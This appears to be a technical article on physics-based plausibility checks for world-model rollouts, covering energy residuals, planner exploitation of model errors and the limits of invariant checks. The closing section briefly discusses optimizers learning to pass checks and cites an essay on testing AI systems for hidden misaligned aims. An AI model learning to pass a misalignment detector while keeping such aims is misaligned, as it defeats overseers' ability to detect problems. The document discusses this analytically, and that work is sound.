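# Physical-plausibility checks on rollouts of learned world models

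## Learned world models, conserved quantities and how a check is computed

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts future states or images of an environment, usually given the actions taken in it. Engineers use world models as learned simulators. A robot controller can practise in one for millions of steps without wearing out a robot, and a planner can compare many action sequences before committing to one. To predict more than one step ahead, the model repeatedly takes its own prediction as its next input. The resulting sequence is called a rollout, or imagined trajectory. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves the unqualified word "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment. The distinction is useful because a decision based on a rollout is made before the real trajectory exists.

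A physical-plausibility check measures how badly a rollout breaks a law that every real trajectory obeys, such as the conservation of energy. If an imagined ball gains speed on level ground with nothing pushing it, an observer can tell that the prediction is wrong without seeing what the real ball would have done. Such checks matter in practice because planners and reinforcement learners (programs that improve a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and reward) search for futures that score well, and an impossible future may score better than any possible one.

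### Three kinds of model

The simplest world models work on measured states. Ramesh and Ravindran (2022), in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an ordinary neural network on simulated robot arms and poles. The network takes the joint positions, joint velocities and motor torques at one time step and predicts the positions and velocities at the next. Training minimizes the absolute difference between the predicted and recorded next states. An energy check is easy for such a model because its output already includes the positions and velocities needed to compute the energy.

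Camera images do not give joint angles directly, so many models first compress each image into a latent state, an internal vector that represents the scene, and predict how that vector changes. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents. In Oh's description, an encoder turns the observation into a latent state, a dynamics model predicts the next one, a decoder turns latent states back into images, and a recurrent state carries information from earlier frames. The model needs this information because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) lists the three standard Dreamer losses. The reconstruction loss trains the latent state to hold enough information to redraw the image. The dynamics loss pulls the predicted latent state toward the one the encoder infers from the real next frame, and the representation loss pulls the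 encoder's latent state toward the dynamics model's prediction.

Action-conditioned video generators produce the future frames themselves. For *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general-purpose video generator on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 robot platforms to render three camera views of a commanded motion's effects. They trained it with flow matching, which *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) writes out for a similar model. Training mixes the compressed real video x₀ with random noise ε to get (1 − t)x₀ + tε, where t is the proportion of noise. The network receives this mixture along with the starting observation and the robot's actions. The loss is the squared difference between the network's output and ε − x₀, the direction from the real video to the noise. A network that has learned this direction for every mixture can start from pure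 noise and work back to a plausible video.

The boundary between latent models and video generators is now blurry. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) compresses Minecraft video into latent representations and trains a transformer to restore clean representations from noisy ones. It then improves its policy by reinforcement learning on the world model's rollouts alone.

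### Why none of them conserves anything by construction

All of these losses measure distance from recorded data, and none contains a mass, a force or an energy. A model with exactly zero loss in every situation would conserve whatever the data conserve, but no trained network achieves this, so the kind of error that remains matters.

Two predictions with the same training loss can have very different energy errors. Suppose a pendulum with a 1 kg bob on a 1 m rod passes its lowest point at 3.13 m/s. One prediction gets the angle wrong by 0.1 radian, and another makes the angular velocity too high by 0.1 radian per second. An absolute-error loss that weights angle and angular velocity equally penalizes both predictions the same, but the wrong angle adds about 0.05 J of energy and the wrong velocity about 0.32 J, more than six times as much. Training on this loss therefore doesn't prioritize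 removing the error that affects energy more. The loss is even less closely tied to energy when the model predicts pixels, because no single frame shows the bob's speed.

In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on three textbook systems: a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. They trained a diffusion model, which generates output by removing noise, to predict one-step changes of state, and ran it for 200 steps. The mean squared error of the rollouts was small, between 0.0003 and 0.006, but their energy fluctuated 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true trajectories, even though the sampling procedure nudged every step back toward a learned energy level. These ratios are so large partly because energy is almost constant in the true trajectories. For the pendulum, the fluctuation over the one-second rollout was small, about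 0.023 J in a system whose energy can reach about 14 J above its minimum.

Longer rollouts are another matter, because each step inherits the errors of all the steps before it. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) describes the rollout as one function applied again and again to its own output, and *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) includes a short proof of how fast the error can grow. Suppose that a single prediction from a correct state is off by at most ε, and that the model stretches the gap between two nearby states by at most a factor L per step. Then the error after any step is at most L times the previous error, plus ε. Starting from zero, this adds up after K steps to at most

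ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1, and 11.6 for L = 1.1. Actual errors may be well below these bounds. Still, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this growth with rollout length as a reason many practical methods keep rollouts short. Ramesh and Ravindran, for example, trained their policies on rollouts of only 16 steps.

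Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, trained a plain network to predict single steps of three bodies moving under gravity, then ran it for 2,000 steps, a hundred times its training horizon. In the median episode, the relative energy drift, |E(t) − E(0)| / |E(0)|, was 2.6 after 100 steps and had passed 10,000 by step 500. By the end, 61 of the 192 rollouts contained non-finite numbers. Three-body motion is chaotic, so accurate positions should not be expected after 2,000 steps. But energy stays constant along every true trajectory, so its drift is a physical error even in a chaotic system.

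The same decay is less obvious at first in models that work from images. Xiao and Ghaffari (2026), in *LaWM*, observe that latent models mostly use an unconstrained neural network for the transition, and that a rollout may look reasonable over a short horizon while gradually drifting in energy or geometry. When a policy chooses actions from predicted frames, as in the closed-loop evaluation in *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), a bad frame also changes the next action, so the error spreads from the physics to the behaviour.

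Developers try to limit the errors that accumulate during a rollout. Hafner and colleagues had their network predict clean representations directly, because the usual alternative let subtle errors build up frame by frame. They also slightly corrupt the past frames the model sees, so that it learns to tolerate its own imperfect output. Davies and colleagues trained PrimeSim on its own generated histories and report coherent rollouts of up to 105 seconds. These measures keep a rollout looking like the training data for longer, but they do not build any conserved quantity into the model. Some networks of a different design do have mechanics built in.

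### Invariants and physics residuals

An invariant is a quantity that stays constant along every true trajectory of a system, such as the energy of an isolated, frictionless pendulum. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, adds the condition that the quantity must differ between trajectories. Without this condition, the number seven would count as an invariant, even though it is useless as a check.

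A physics residual is the amount by which a prediction fails to satisfy a physical law, computed without knowing the true outcome. For an isolated system with an energy invariant it is simply

R(t) = E(t) − E(0).

Here E is the kinetic plus potential energy of the predicted state. If R is not zero, energy has been created or destroyed.

Robots have motors, and real joints have friction, so their energy is supposed to change. The work-energy balance accounts for this. Write W(t) for the work that the actuators have done on the system up to time t, and D(t) for the energy that friction, air drag and the like have removed from the motion. Then

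R(t) = E(t) − E(0) − W(t) + D(t).

For a rotating joint, W is the motor torque multiplied by the angle turned, summed over the steps. It is negative when the motor brakes. Ramesh and Ravindran applied this balance to 10,000 imagined trajectories in each of their environments, taking the absolute difference between the change in total energy and the work done by the actuators. They could leave D out because their simulated robots had no friction or contacts.

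Outside the laboratory, D is usually the least known term, but its sign is known because friction can only take energy out of the motion. E(t) − E(0) should therefore never exceed W(t), however much friction there is, and this gives a one-sided check. A rollout that breaks the inequality has gained energy without a source. Energy loss is harder to judge, because it may be a modelling error or plausible friction.

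The same idea applies to fluids and other continuous fields, where the law is a differential equation rather than one conserved number. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, put a network's predicted field into the equation, estimate the derivatives from neighbouring grid points, and record the amount left over at each point, which is zero for an exact solution.

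### A pendulum, checked by hand

Suppose the 1 kg bob is released from rest with its 1 m rod at 60 degrees from the vertical. We treat the rod as weightless and use g = 9.8 m/s². The bob starts 1 − cos 60° = 0.5 m above its lowest point, so its energy relative to that point is 1 × 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9 J. At the bottom, all of this energy is kinetic, so ½mv² = 4.9 J and the speed is 3.13 m/s.

Suppose a world model's rollout has the bob pass the bottom at 3.5 m/s. Its kinetic energy there is ½ × 3.5² = 6.1 J. The residual is 6.1 − 4.9, or about 1.2 J, which is a quarter of the energy the bob started with. No motor was running, and friction could only have slowed the bob, so the prediction is impossible. Calculating the residual did not require a recording of a real pendulum.

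If a motor on the pivot does 1 J of work during the descent, the bob should arrive with 5.9 J, or at 3.44 m/s. The same predicted speed of 3.5 m/s then leaves a residual of only about 0.2 J, so the rollout that looked absurd is nearly right. In a driven system, constant energy can also be a violation. If the motor does its 1 J but the rollout still has the bob arriving at 3.13 m/s, the energy is constant and the residual is −1 J. Either the missing joule went into friction or the model left out the motor's work.

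### Checks other than energy

Several further checks follow the same pattern, though not all of them rest on a conservation law.

| Check | What to compute | Conservation law? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Change in energy, minus work done, plus dissipation | Yes | Every route in and out must be counted |
| Momentum | Change in total momentum, minus the push of outside forces over time | Yes | Outside forces must be known or absent |
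| Mass | Change in total mass, minus what crossed the boundary | Yes, in everyday mechanics | Needs a closed region or a known flow |
| Object permanence | Objects that vanish or appear without cause | No | Hiding, breaking and leaving the view are all legitimate |
| Impenetrability | Depth by which solid bodies overlap | No | Some overlap is normal where surfaces give way |

Checking momentum as well as energy is useful because each check can work where the other fails. Suppose a 1 kg block moving at 2 m/s hits an identical block at rest and sticks to it. The pair moves off at 1 m/s, so momentum stays at 2 kg·m/s, but kinetic energy falls from 2 J to 1 J because the other joule goes into heat and deformation. An energy check with no dissipation term would flag this ordinary collision as a violation. An energy check suits the pendulum better, because gravity and the pivot constantly change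 the bob's momentum, and a momentum check is useless unless the force at the pivot is known.

Object permanence is about objects rather than a measured quantity. It is related to conservation of mass, but mass can stay constant when an object doesn't persist, as when a cup breaks into twelve pieces or a video model replaces it with a different cup of the same weight. Impenetrability is an inequality on positions that holds or fails at each instant, and it doesn't require anything to stay constant over time. Zero overlap is not quite the right standard, though. *Computation*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used robotics simulator MuJoCo, defends a contact model in which bodies press slightly into each other, on the grounds that all physical materials deform.

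All these checks also assume that the environment obeys the law being tested. Conservation of energy, for example, is a poor test for a world model of Minecraft, where stone blocks stay in the air without support.

### What a check needs

A check needs states, or measurements accurate enough to replace them. A network trained on joint positions and velocities outputs states directly. A latent model outputs a vector with no labelled coordinates, which one must decode or map to states with a learned readout. A video model outputs pixels, from which one must first recover positions, speeds and a scale in metres. Each of these steps adds error. Even if one tracks the pendulum bob perfectly at ten frames per second, dividing the straight-line distance between two frames by the time between them gives a speed of 3.105 m/s at the bottom, which makes the computed energy 0.08 J too low. Kinetic energy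 depends on the square of the speed, so a given speed error causes a larger energy error at higher speeds. In the example, an error of 0.1 m/s changes the energy by about a third of a joule.

The check also needs the system's masses and dimensions. An error in the mass hardly matters for the undriven pendulum, because mass multiplies every term, so the gain is a quarter of the starting energy whether the bob weighs one kilogram or ten. With a motor, the mass no longer cancels. If the bob is really 1 kg and the check assumes 1.1 kg, the residual rises from about 0.2 J to about 0.35 J with no change in the rollout. The check must also account for forces, including motor torques, friction, and any push from outside the modelled system. Records usually include commanded torques but not contact forces.

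The last step is to set a threshold, the size of residual at which a rollout counts as suspect. Dividing the residual by the starting energy, as Wang and colleagues do, helps to compare different systems, but the zero of potential energy is arbitrary. If height is measured from the pivot, a pendulum that starts at rest in the horizontal position has zero energy, so its relative drift is undefined. For a single system, a threshold in joules may be simpler.

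### The numerical noise floor

The threshold must be above zero because even a correct simulator leaves a residual. The simulator approximates continuous motion in small time steps, using a rule called an integrator, and each step has a small error.

The most obvious rule, explicit Euler, computes the new position from the old velocity and the new velocity from the old acceleration. For small swings of a 1 m pendulum and a time step of h seconds, this multiplies the energy by 1 + 9.8h² at every step. With h = 0.01, the energy grows by about 10 percent per second, even though the equations of motion are exactly right. Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position. With the same time step, the energy then oscillates within about 1.6 percent of its correct value instead of growing, because the rule preserves a quantity close to, but not equal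 to, the energy. Wang and colleagues used leapfrog, a more accurate scheme that also preserves a quantity close to the energy, and the difference between the two shrinks roughly with the square of the time step.

Mature simulators show the same effect. The MuJoCo manual describes a complicated pendulum mechanism that, with identical physics in each run, diverges quickly under the simulator's Euler integrator, loses energy under an implicit one, and conserves energy well under a fourth-order Runge-Kutta scheme. Simulations of structures and materials show a milder version. *Statement of energy balance*, a manual page for such software, defines a total as the sum of every form of energy in a model minus the external work. This total is expected to be only approximately constant, generally with an error of less than 1 percent.

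The residual in correct reference data is the numerical noise floor, and it varies widely between set-ups. Bukowski and colleagues generated their pendulum data with a very strict error tolerance and found energy drifts of between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ in their reference trajectories. Bao used a standard pendulum from the Gymnasium collection of test environments, which has a semi-implicit integrator, and found that the energy of the *true* trajectories oscillated by about 12 percent without lasting drift. A world model that copied this simulator perfectly would show the same oscillation. It is therefore sensible to run the check on reference trajectories first, with the same formula, time step and measurement method, and to treat only the excess over the reference residual as evidence against the model.

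For the pendulum above, the floor determines which rollouts look suspect. A floor of 12 percent of 4.9 J is about 0.6 J, so the undriven rollout's 1.2 J gain still stands out, but the driven rollout's 0.2 J is below the floor. With a floor of 1 percent, or 0.05 J, both rollouts would be suspect.

When no reference data exist, Gopakumar and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the threshold from the model's own output. They compute residuals for many predictions from similar starting conditions and choose the value below which, for example, 90 percent of them fall. Residuals for new predictions from the same range of conditions will then fall below the threshold at that rate. This guarantee applies to the residual, not to the prediction's distance from the truth. The threshold identifies predictions that are unusually unphysical *for this model*, so if the model is bad everywhere, the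 threshold will be high enough to let bad predictions pass.

*NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) checks predicted air flow around aircraft wings by evaluating a coarse version of the flow equations on the predicted field, without solving them. The resulting residual is not zero even on the reference solution that the network trained on. Drawing on the older theory of numerical error, Jabbary and Ghanavati also warn that the size of a residual is not an estimate of the size of the error. Converting one to the other requires knowing how strongly a violation at each point affects the quantity of interest, which the residual alone does not show. They therefore use the residual to rank predictions by trustworthiness and a separate calibration to bound the actual error.

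## Theory: why optimizers find model errors, and which errors an invariant can reveal

A threshold calibrated on typical predictions may fail on the predictions a planner acts on, because the planner compares many rollouts and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. That value may be high because the plan is good or because a model error raised it, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the value alone.

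### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would all turn out equally well in reality. The model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so no single estimate is biased. But the planner picks the highest estimate, and the highest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2σ. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close formula for the expected maximum of n draws, in standard deviations:

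(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

This comes to 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. The winning estimate therefore becomes less trustworthy as the search gets longer, but only slowly.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they choose. The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options. If all three have the same true value, the estimate for the chosen one is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The excess falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 if they are two apart, in which case the chooser finds the best option 92 percent of the time.

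A plan can be a good choice even if its estimate is inflated, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out. A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives both the chosen plan's real advantage and the error in its estimate. If the true values of the 1,000 plans vary as much as the errors do, the chosen plan is 2.3σ better than the average plan, and its estimate is 2.3σ too high. If the true values vary three times as much as the errors, the chosen plan is 9.2σ better than average, and its estimate is only 1.0σ too high.

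The planner is more likely to choose a worse plan when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose 900 of the plans resemble the training data, have a true value of 10, and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 100 are unfamiliar, have a true value of 8, and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking familiar plan will have an estimate of about 11.6, and the best-looking unfamiliar plan about 13. The planner will choose an unfamiliar plan in about 97 percent of such searches, even though every familiar plan is better and the model is accurate on the familiar plans. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also argues, about policies in general, that high accuracy on the training data doesn't prevent an optimizer from exploiting the errors that remain.

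*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) notes that averaging more rollouts of each plan reduces the random scatter in the plan's estimated value but not the model's bias. It also notes that scoring more candidate plans makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) measured the effect for learned scorers, which are models trained on preference labels to judge robot behaviour. The main experiments used the true simulator for planning, so any failure came from the scorer, not the predicted physics. In one test, a scorer trained on 500 synthetic comparisons chose among N sampled actions. From N = 16 upward, its choices were worse than executing one noisy action.

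The 3.2σ figure assumes independent errors, but a real world model's errors are partly shared across plans. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the expected excess falls to about 1.0σ, because an error common to all plans doesn't affect which one is chosen. Where the plans come from also matters. *CriticJEPA* (2026) improved control without changing the learned dynamics by having a separate component propose plans and using the world model mainly to judge them. A planner that chooses among sensible proposals has fewer chances to reach regions where the model is badly wrong.

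### When the model reverses a ranking

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation by a reversal like the one between the familiar and unfamiliar plans. Write J(π) for the true value of a policy π, meaning the total reward it earns on average when later rewards count for less, and Ĵ(π) for the value predicted with the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

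J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

An optimizer that relies on the model will rank π′ above π, although π is better in reality. The definition follows an earlier one for reward hacking, where the error is in the reward instead of the dynamics.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the action probabilities. On such a set, a world model is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies exactly matches their true ranking. The theorem excludes the trivial case where all the policies have the same value, in reality or in the model. A trained network that is slightly wrong nearly everywhere is unlikely to rank every policy correctly.

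The proof compares two gradients. At any policy, the gradient of J is the direction that raises the true value fastest, and the gradient of Ĵ is the direction that raises the predicted value fastest. Unless they point in exactly the same direction, some change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. Suppose the true gradient is (1, 0) and the model's is (0.9, 0.44), about 26 degrees off. A small step in the direction (−0.2, 1) lowers the true value in proportion to 0.2 and raises the predicted value in proportion to −0.18 + 0.44 = 0.26. The policies before and after this step are therefore an exploiting pair.

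In the remaining case, the gradients line up throughout the open set. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so a relation between such functions that holds on a small patch holds everywhere. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this to show that a model whose gradients line up on one patch must rank all policies correctly. Restricting the optimizer to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones, therefore doesn't remove the problem, because a model that misranks any policies will also misrank some pair within the restricted set.

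The theorem proves only that a misranked pair exists, not that an optimizer will choose the wrong member of it. In the example above, a step along the model's gradient still raises the true value, because the two gradients mostly agree. The optimizer is more likely to go wrong near the true optimum, where the true gradient shrinks to zero but the error in the model's gradient may not, so the optimizer can keep moving when it should stop. The definition also depends only on order, so a reversal that lowers the reward by a millionth counts the same as one that destroys a robot.

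The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, whereas a pendulum's angle is continuous. The theorem does not cover a planner that compares 1,000 fixed plans, because a finite list contains no open set. No general rule is known for finite lists. Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct a two-state task with three policies: one that earns the reward at every step, one that never earns it, and one that earns it in only one of the states. Every world model, however bad, ranks these three correctly.

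### The safe horizon

Bhamidipaty and colleagues exclude negligible reversals by counting only those in which the true gap and the predicted gap both exceed a tolerance ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so ε = 1 is the most a policy can earn in one step. The model error δ is the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, over all current states and actions. If δ = 0.01, the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most 0.01. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. For γ = 0.99, h is 100 steps.

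The derivation starts from a known result, the simulation lemma, in a tight form that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024. It says that the true and predicted values of any policy differ by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

For both gaps in a reversal to exceed ε, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. This can't happen as long as B is at most ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

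H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is ½(2 + √400) = 11 steps. (As a check, B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.) With δ = 0.0001, it is ½(2 + √40,000) = 101 steps. A model that is a hundred times more accurate therefore allows planning only about nine times as far ahead. A looser rule, h < √(ε/δ), is easier to remember and gives 10 and 100 steps.

No better guarantee is possible from ε and δ alone, because Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a case that reaches the limit. In their example, one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state, while the other has a probability δ per step of moving it to a state that gives no reward and that it cannot leave. The world model swaps the effects of the two actions.

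Planning beyond the safe horizon doesn't mean that the planner will exploit model errors, because most models are not wrong in the worst possible way. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners' predicted returns with the returns they received. The predictions were too high by 2.1 to 2.2 with 10-step plans and by 2.4 to 2.6 with 30-step plans, a much smaller increase than in the worst case. A planner that combined gradient-based optimization with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did. The way the value estimate was trained biases it upward, which was expected to produce an excess of about this size, so not all of the excess can be attributed to search.

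Total variation also penalizes small errors heavily in physical systems. If both reality and the model are deterministic, a prediction that is off by a millimetre puts all its probability on the wrong state, so δ = 1. The formula then gives H = 1 + ε, which is two steps when the tolerance ε is 1. Robots plan much further ahead than that with imperfect models, because a millimetre usually makes little difference to the reward. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how quickly the need for accuracy grows with the horizon than for setting a limit for any particular robot.

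### Which errors an invariant registers

A physics residual asks less of a model than a value guarantee does, since it tests only one quantity. To see what it registers, let x be the true state, e a small error in the predicted state, and C an invariant. To first order,

C(x + e) − C(x) ≈ ∇C(x) · e,

where the gradient ∇C lists how fast C changes with each state variable. An error along the gradient changes C the most. An error at right angles to it moves the state along the level set, the set of all states with the same value of C, and produces no residual.

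The pendulum from the previous section, with its 1 kg bob and 1 m rod, has energy E = ½ω² + 9.8(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle and ω the angular velocity. Its gradient is (9.8 sin θ, ω). At the lowest point this is (0, 3.13), so to first order a velocity error of 0.1 changes the energy by 0.31 J and an angle error does not change it. The 0.05 J that the angle error added in the earlier example is a second-order effect. At the end of a 60-degree swing the bob is momentarily still and the gradient is (8.5, 0), so the energy check is sensitive to angle errors there but barely responds to velocity errors.

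A state with n variables can be wrong in n independent directions, and one invariant reveals error in only one of them. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint. If errors are equally likely in every direction once the variables are on a common scale, an energy check detects on average one fourteenth of the squared error, about 7 percent. Consistent with this, Bao found that even for a single pendulum, pulling a latent model's rollouts back toward their initial value of an energy-like invariant reduced the image error by only about 3 percent.

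An invariant's residual sets a lower limit on the model's error. *From Data to Laws* (2026) shows that an invariant can change under a learned model no faster than the size of its gradient times the model's error, so the error must be at least the residual divided by the size of the gradient. In the earlier rollout, the bob passed the bottom at 3.5 m/s with 1.2 J too much energy. The gradient there is at most 3.5, so the speed must be wrong by at least 0.35 m/s, and the actual error is 0.37 m/s. A residual of zero, however, puts no upper limit on the error.

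Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, prove a stronger version for whole trajectories. If a model follows the correct path at the wrong speed, so that every state variable changes λ times as fast as it should, all invariants stay exactly constant, because they determine where a trajectory lies and not how quickly the system moves along it. For example, if a world model runs the 60-degree pendulum 5 percent too fast, then after ten full swings, or about 21.5 seconds, the real bob is back where it started and the predicted bob is at the far end, 1.7 m away, although both have the same energy of 4.9 J.

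The example assumes that the model outputs velocity as a separate variable. If the check instead calculates velocity from successive positions, the predicted bob appears to pass the bottom at 3.29 m/s and the residual is 0.5 J, which is easy to spot. But if the prediction runs half a swing behind reality at the right speed, neither method reveals the error, because the rollout is still a physically valid pendulum trajectory, though not this pendulum's.

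Lassen and colleagues rank tests by strength, with invariants as the weakest. Budgets are stronger. They compare the change in any quantity, conserved or not, with the change given by the law of motion. An angular momentum budget detects the fast pendulum because its angular momentum changes 5 percent faster than gravity can change it. The strongest test is the full differential residual, which is the difference at each instant between the predicted rate of change and the rate given by the equations of motion. But computing it requires the complete equations, and anyone who has those can often simulate the system directly. Invariants are attractive because checking them requires much less knowledge of the system.

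For some purposes, the errors that invariant checks miss don't matter. The motion of three stars in close encounters is chaotic, so individual simulated orbits are unreliable. But Portegies Zwart and Boekholt (2014), in *On the minimal accuracy required for simulating self-gravitating systems*, conjecture that a large collection of such runs has the right statistics as long as each run conserves energy to better than one part in ten. In *On the Reliability of N-body Simulations* (2014), a few runs with gross energy errors biased the average size of the resulting binary orbits, and discarding the runs above that limit removed the bias. Correct statistics are not enough for a robot catching a ball, which has to predict where the ball will be at a particular moment.

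### Two balls that pass through each other

A second conservation law narrows things down, but it may still leave an impossible outcome. Suppose a 1 kg ball moving at 3 m/s along a line meets a 2 kg ball at rest. The total momentum is 3 kg·m/s and the kinetic energy is 4.5 J. If v₁ and v₂ are the velocities afterwards and the collision is perfectly elastic, then

v₁ + 2v₂ = 3 and ½v₁² + v₂² = 4.5.

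Substituting v₁ = 3 − 2v₂ into the second equation gives 3v₂² − 6v₂ = 0, so v₂ is either 2 or 0. The first solution is the real collision, in which the light ball bounces back at 1 m/s and the heavy one moves off at 2 m/s. In the second, the light ball continues at 3 m/s and the heavy one stays at rest, so the balls have passed through each other. Both solutions conserve momentum and energy exactly, the second because neither ball's velocity changes.

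Ruling out the second solution requires a test of impenetrability, but checking sampled frames for overlap can miss the violation. If each ball has a radius of 5 cm, the balls overlap for only 0.2 m of travel, or 0.067 seconds. At ten frames per second, the whole overlap can fall between two frames. On a line, checking the order of the balls is safer, since the one that starts on the left must stay on the left.

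When two balls collide in a plane, they have four velocity components afterward, but conservation of momentum and energy gives only three equations. Many outcomes therefore satisfy both laws, and the correct one depends on where the balls touched. A world model that gets the point of contact wrong can send both balls in the wrong directions without producing a momentum or energy residual.

### Friction, contact, motors and unknown masses

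Real balls also lose some energy when they collide. If the two balls stick together, they move off at 1 m/s with 1.5 J between them. The kinetic energy after a real collision can therefore be anything from 1.5 J to 4.5 J, depending on the materials. If we don't know the materials, we can only check that the energy falls within this 3 J range, and we will miss any error in the bounce that keeps it there.

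Friction has a similar effect over longer times. A block sliding at 2 m/s on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.2 stops after about 1 m, but in a model that has learned a coefficient of 0.4, it stops after about half a metre. Both blocks only lose energy, so both pass the one-sided check described in the previous section. A damped system may also have no useful invariant to test. As Bao points out, every trajectory of a damped pendulum ends at the same resting point, so any continuous quantity that stayed constant along all of them would have the same value everywhere.

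When a motor drives the system, the energy check is only as accurate as the estimate of the motor's work. If the torque is uncertain by 5 percent and the motor does 100 J of work, the energy balance is uncertain by 5 J, which is more than the pendulum's total energy in the earlier example. Unrecorded contact forces cause the same problem for momentum, because each footfall changes a walking robot's momentum by an amount the check can't independently confirm.

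If the check uses wrong masses, an incorrect rollout can score better than the correct one. Suppose the heavy ball has a mass of 2 kg but the check uses 2.2 kg. For the true outcome, the computed momentum rises from 3 to 3.4 kg·m/s and the computed energy from 4.5 to 4.9 J, so the correct rollout appears to break both conservation laws. The rollout where the balls pass through each other has no residual, because the heavy ball never moves and its mass does not affect the totals. Estimating the mass from the rollout under test would be worse still. If a model wrongly predicts that the light ball stops dead and the heavy one leaves at 1 m/s, an estimated mass of 3 kg makes the momentum balance exactly.

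### The residual as an objective and as an audit

A planner can use the residual during its search, by subtracting a penalty from the predicted value or by discarding plans above a threshold. Alternatively, a developer can compute the residual only for the final plan, after the search ends. The formula is the same, but a low residual is better evidence in the second case.

In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, suppose each value error is the sum of two independent parts, each with standard deviation σ. The residual measures one part, and the other lies along the level set. If the planner chooses by predicted value alone, it overestimates the chosen plan's value by 4.6σ on average. If it first discards the 900 plans with the largest residuals, the excess falls to about 2.5σ. Some of this reduction comes from comparing fewer plans, since discarding 900 at random would lower the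 excess to 3.5σ. If the residual measured only a fourteenth of the squared error, as for the seven-joint arm, the filter would lower the excess to 3.4σ, hardly better than discarding plans at random. Any trial of a physics filter should therefore include a random filter that discards the same number of plans.

After filtering, almost all the remaining error is of a kind the residual can't detect. Every surviving plan has a low residual, whether or not the model predicts its outcome correctly, so the chosen plan's low residual is little further evidence that its prediction is correct.

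Optimization that adjusts a policy or a model step by step to reduce the residual may also find ways to satisfy the formula without predicting correctly. For instance, a scene in which nothing moves conserves energy perfectly. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025), which trains video generators with rewards based on Newton's laws, describes one such shortcut, in which the generator minimizes motion by making objects vanish from the video. Its physics constraints are partly meant to counter this.

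*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay about testing AI systems for hidden bad aims, illustrates the difference by comparing two ways to find a French speaker. If Bob stops passers-by and asks each to translate a phrase, the first to succeed will probably speak French. If he instead puts up a poster offering a million pounds for the translation, the first passer-by will look it up, and Bob will learn nothing about who speaks French.

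Suppose half of a planner's proposed plans rest on sound predictions, and a physics check passes 95 percent of the sound plans and 20 percent of the unsound ones. A plan that passes then has an 83 percent chance of being sound. If the planner has learned to produce unsound plans that pass as often as sound ones, that chance falls back to 50 percent, and passing the check no longer helps identify sound plans.

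An audit can't make up for a poor source of plans either. If only 1 percent of the proposed plans are sound, as may happen on a hard task, a plan that passes the same check has less than a 5 percent chance of being sound.

Some checks may still be worth including in training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the French-speaker essay, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve, and that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. For a world model, this could mean training with an energy penalty and keeping an impenetrability check for the audit. The reserved check also has to be independent of the model in other ways. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that shared data and representations can make a model and its evaluator fail together. An energy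 formula from a mechanics textbook doesn't share the model's training data, but if the positions it needs come from the model's own decoder, a decoder error affects both the model and the check.

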